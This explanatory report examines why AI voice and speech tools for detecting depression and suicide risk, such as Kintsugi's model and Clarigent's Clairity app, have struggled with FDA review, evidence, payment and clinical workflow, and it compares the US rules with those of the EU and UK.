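The pivotal study was due to finish on November 30, 2025, ten weeks before the company closed. The FDA aims to decide most De Novo requests within 150 days of review, so even a request filed the next day would probably still have been pending at the closure. The study may also have run late, since ClinicalTrials.Veeva still listed it as enrolling in 2026. That status may be out of date, though, because DecenTrialz (2025) shows that the sponsor's record dates from April 2025.

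Kintsugi released most of its technology, including the Depression/Anxiety Model, under a license that allows commercial use. According to Kintsugi's description of the model, its labels came from questionnaires and most of the speech was American English, although the company had advertised the technology as "language agnostic." Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed record of training and testing that regulators expect. To sell the model as a medical device, a company would probably have to add its own data and repeat much of the validation.

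### What the FDA's advisers heard

The November meeting concerned devices built on generative AI, such as therapy chatbots, but much of its advice also applies to a classifier that outputs a score. Gupta sorted the risks of digital diagnostics into wrong information and information that someone misreads. Either can delay a diagnosis or hide a suicidal crisis. He also asked whether patients understand that software is assessing their health when it analyzes their voice or face during a conversation. In a presentation to the same meeting, Chang described Kintsugi's product as "invisible to the patient" and counted this as an advantage.

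The FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical product that would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician, and they regarded it as much riskier than a prescribed therapy. According to the FDA minutes, an accurate diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and the advisers believed that current AI could not do this reliably. They wanted close agreement with clinicians, randomized trials, and a way for the device to stop and hand over to a person when its output is uncertain. For a product covering several mood disorders, they also asked for "validated multimodal biomarkers," which research on depression has not yet produced.

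Little specific to mental health has followed. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page run by an app company, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorized AI devices in September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen also found no new guidance or second meeting on the subject. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA published a discussion paper in August on the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care generally. Moen's *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (2026) notes that six entries on the FDA's list are autism aids. Gupta had counted two such products, so the six probably include successive versions.

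### An app in eighty schools

Clairity, an app from the Ohio company Clarigent Health, came into use without published evidence of this kind. It transcribed and analyzed counseling sessions to assess young people's suicide risk. More than 80 schools in the Cincinnati area used it, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025).

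The newspaper obtained records from 65 school districts and found that none of the schools using the app had data showing that it helped prevent suicide. A 2023 study concluded that the software could identify signs of poor mental health, but Clarigent funded the study, and its authors included company employees and consultants. The county's juvenile court also tried the app, in 2021, and dropped it two years later because of technical problems.

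The schools could hardly have shown that the app prevented suicides. If 80 schools have 500 students each, and 7 in 100,000 adolescents die by suicide each year, about three of their students would die by suicide each year, far too few to reveal an effect. But the schools could have checked whether the app's warnings matched a clinician's assessment of the same students. The Enquirer reviewed Clarigent's research and found that the app was trained on the language of a mostly white population, so this check would have mattered most for students of color.

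Clarigent left its office and took down its website in early 2025, two months after the newspaper's investigation. Nobody from the company explained why, and the timing alone doesn't show that the investigation caused the closure.

### The wellness label

US rules depend heavily on what a company claims its software is for. At the meeting, FDA psychiatrist Gioia Guerrieri described three levels of regulation. An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a medical device. An app that offers a "skill of the day" to people diagnosed with an anxiety disorder is low-risk, and the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for it. An app that delivers computerized therapy for a psychiatric disorder needs review before it goes on sale.

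The same voice model could therefore be regulated very differently as a "stress" or "energy" score than as a test for depression, even if it produced the same number. Innolitics calls the wellness label one of three "cop-outs," along with the exemption for some software that supports clinicians' decisions and the disclaimer that a product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." Innolitics makes its money from companies that choose FDA review, but others raised the same problem. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the FDA's advisers that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which sells a wellness chatbot, argued that existing guidance already controls the risks of such products.

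Innolitics praises Kintsugi for refusing all three shortcuts. Yet in an awards entry, Kintsugi describes its software as running on a large insurer's care-management platform, which handled 20 million calls a year, while its FDA application was "pending." The entry doesn't establish how many calls the software scored or what anyone did with the results. If this is accurate, the lack of FDA authorization did not keep the product out of use altogether.

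### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in devices that need such an assessment, including rules on data quality and human oversight.

The AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as voice or facial movement, in workplaces and schools. It makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, but under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines this exception is narrow and does not cover, for example, a system for detecting burnout or depression at work. A voice model for call center operators, like the Japanese one, would be hard to deploy in the EU, but the ban would not apply to a certified device in a hospital.

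In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency likewise treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or monitor an illness. In 2025 it published guidance to help developers of digital mental health tools work out whether their products qualify.

### Evidence, delay, payment and workflow

Founders tend to blame the regulator, with some reason. Chang told the FDA meeting that review cycles of a hundred days or more are hard on a startup, and told Hart that much of the time went on teaching the agency about AI. Four one-hour meetings in four years is also a slow pace for agreeing on a study. But the pilot and pivotal studies, run one after the other, took up most of 2024 and 2025. *This Week at FDA* (Eglovitch, 2026) noted that the agency's device center reported authorizing a record number of novel devices for 2025.

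Payment would have been a problem even after authorization. Innolitics lists companies that won FDA authorization for digital treatments and failed anyway. Pear Therapeutics had three authorized products but reported $12.7 million in revenue against $136 million in expenses, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Akili, which made a prescription video game for ADHD, took in $114,000 and spent $15.3 million in one quarter. These failures show that authorization doesn't guarantee customers, but they are only indirect evidence about detectors because the companies sold treatments.

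Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US health research agency, told the FDA's advisers that insurers look for measurable outcomes, lasting use and eventually lower costs, and want evidence from ordinary care as well as trials. Medicare's recent payment rules cover some digital devices for mental health treatment, but not tests. Kintsugi's slides cite an existing billing code for brief behavioral assessments. Clinics can already bill for a questionnaire under that code, so a voice test would have to offer insurers something more.

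The product also has to save clinicians work. Chang argued that paper forms don't fit into a visit of 15 to 17 minutes and that only about 4% of primary care visits include depression screening. Kintsugi therefore expected its test to increase screening fifteenfold, even with 35% of results indeterminate. That estimate assumes the software runs at every visit, and it includes wrong results as well as right ones. Kintsugi wanted patients without a definite result to fill in a questionnaire. At 10% prevalence, the test's published accuracy implies that it would flag about 30% of patients with a definite result. Roughly 550 of every 1,000 patients would then still need a questionnaire or a conversation about their mood.

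Chang also said the software had halved the number of patients who dropped out at a behavioral health clinic. Chang attributed much of the benefit to telling new patients how many visits each therapist's patients usually needed before they felt better. A clinic could estimate these numbers from repeated questionnaires.

Weak evidence is the best-supported explanation outside the companies' own accounts, since no published study shows a detector outperforming a questionnaire in ordinary care or improving patients' health. A faster FDA review would not have changed that, though it might have let Kintsugi finish its study and publish the results. Clairity reached schools despite weak evidence, but nobody there required a test against a clinician's diagnosis. Clinics are harder to enter largely because regulators and insurers ask for such evidence, and the companies have had to pay for it before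 they had much to sell.
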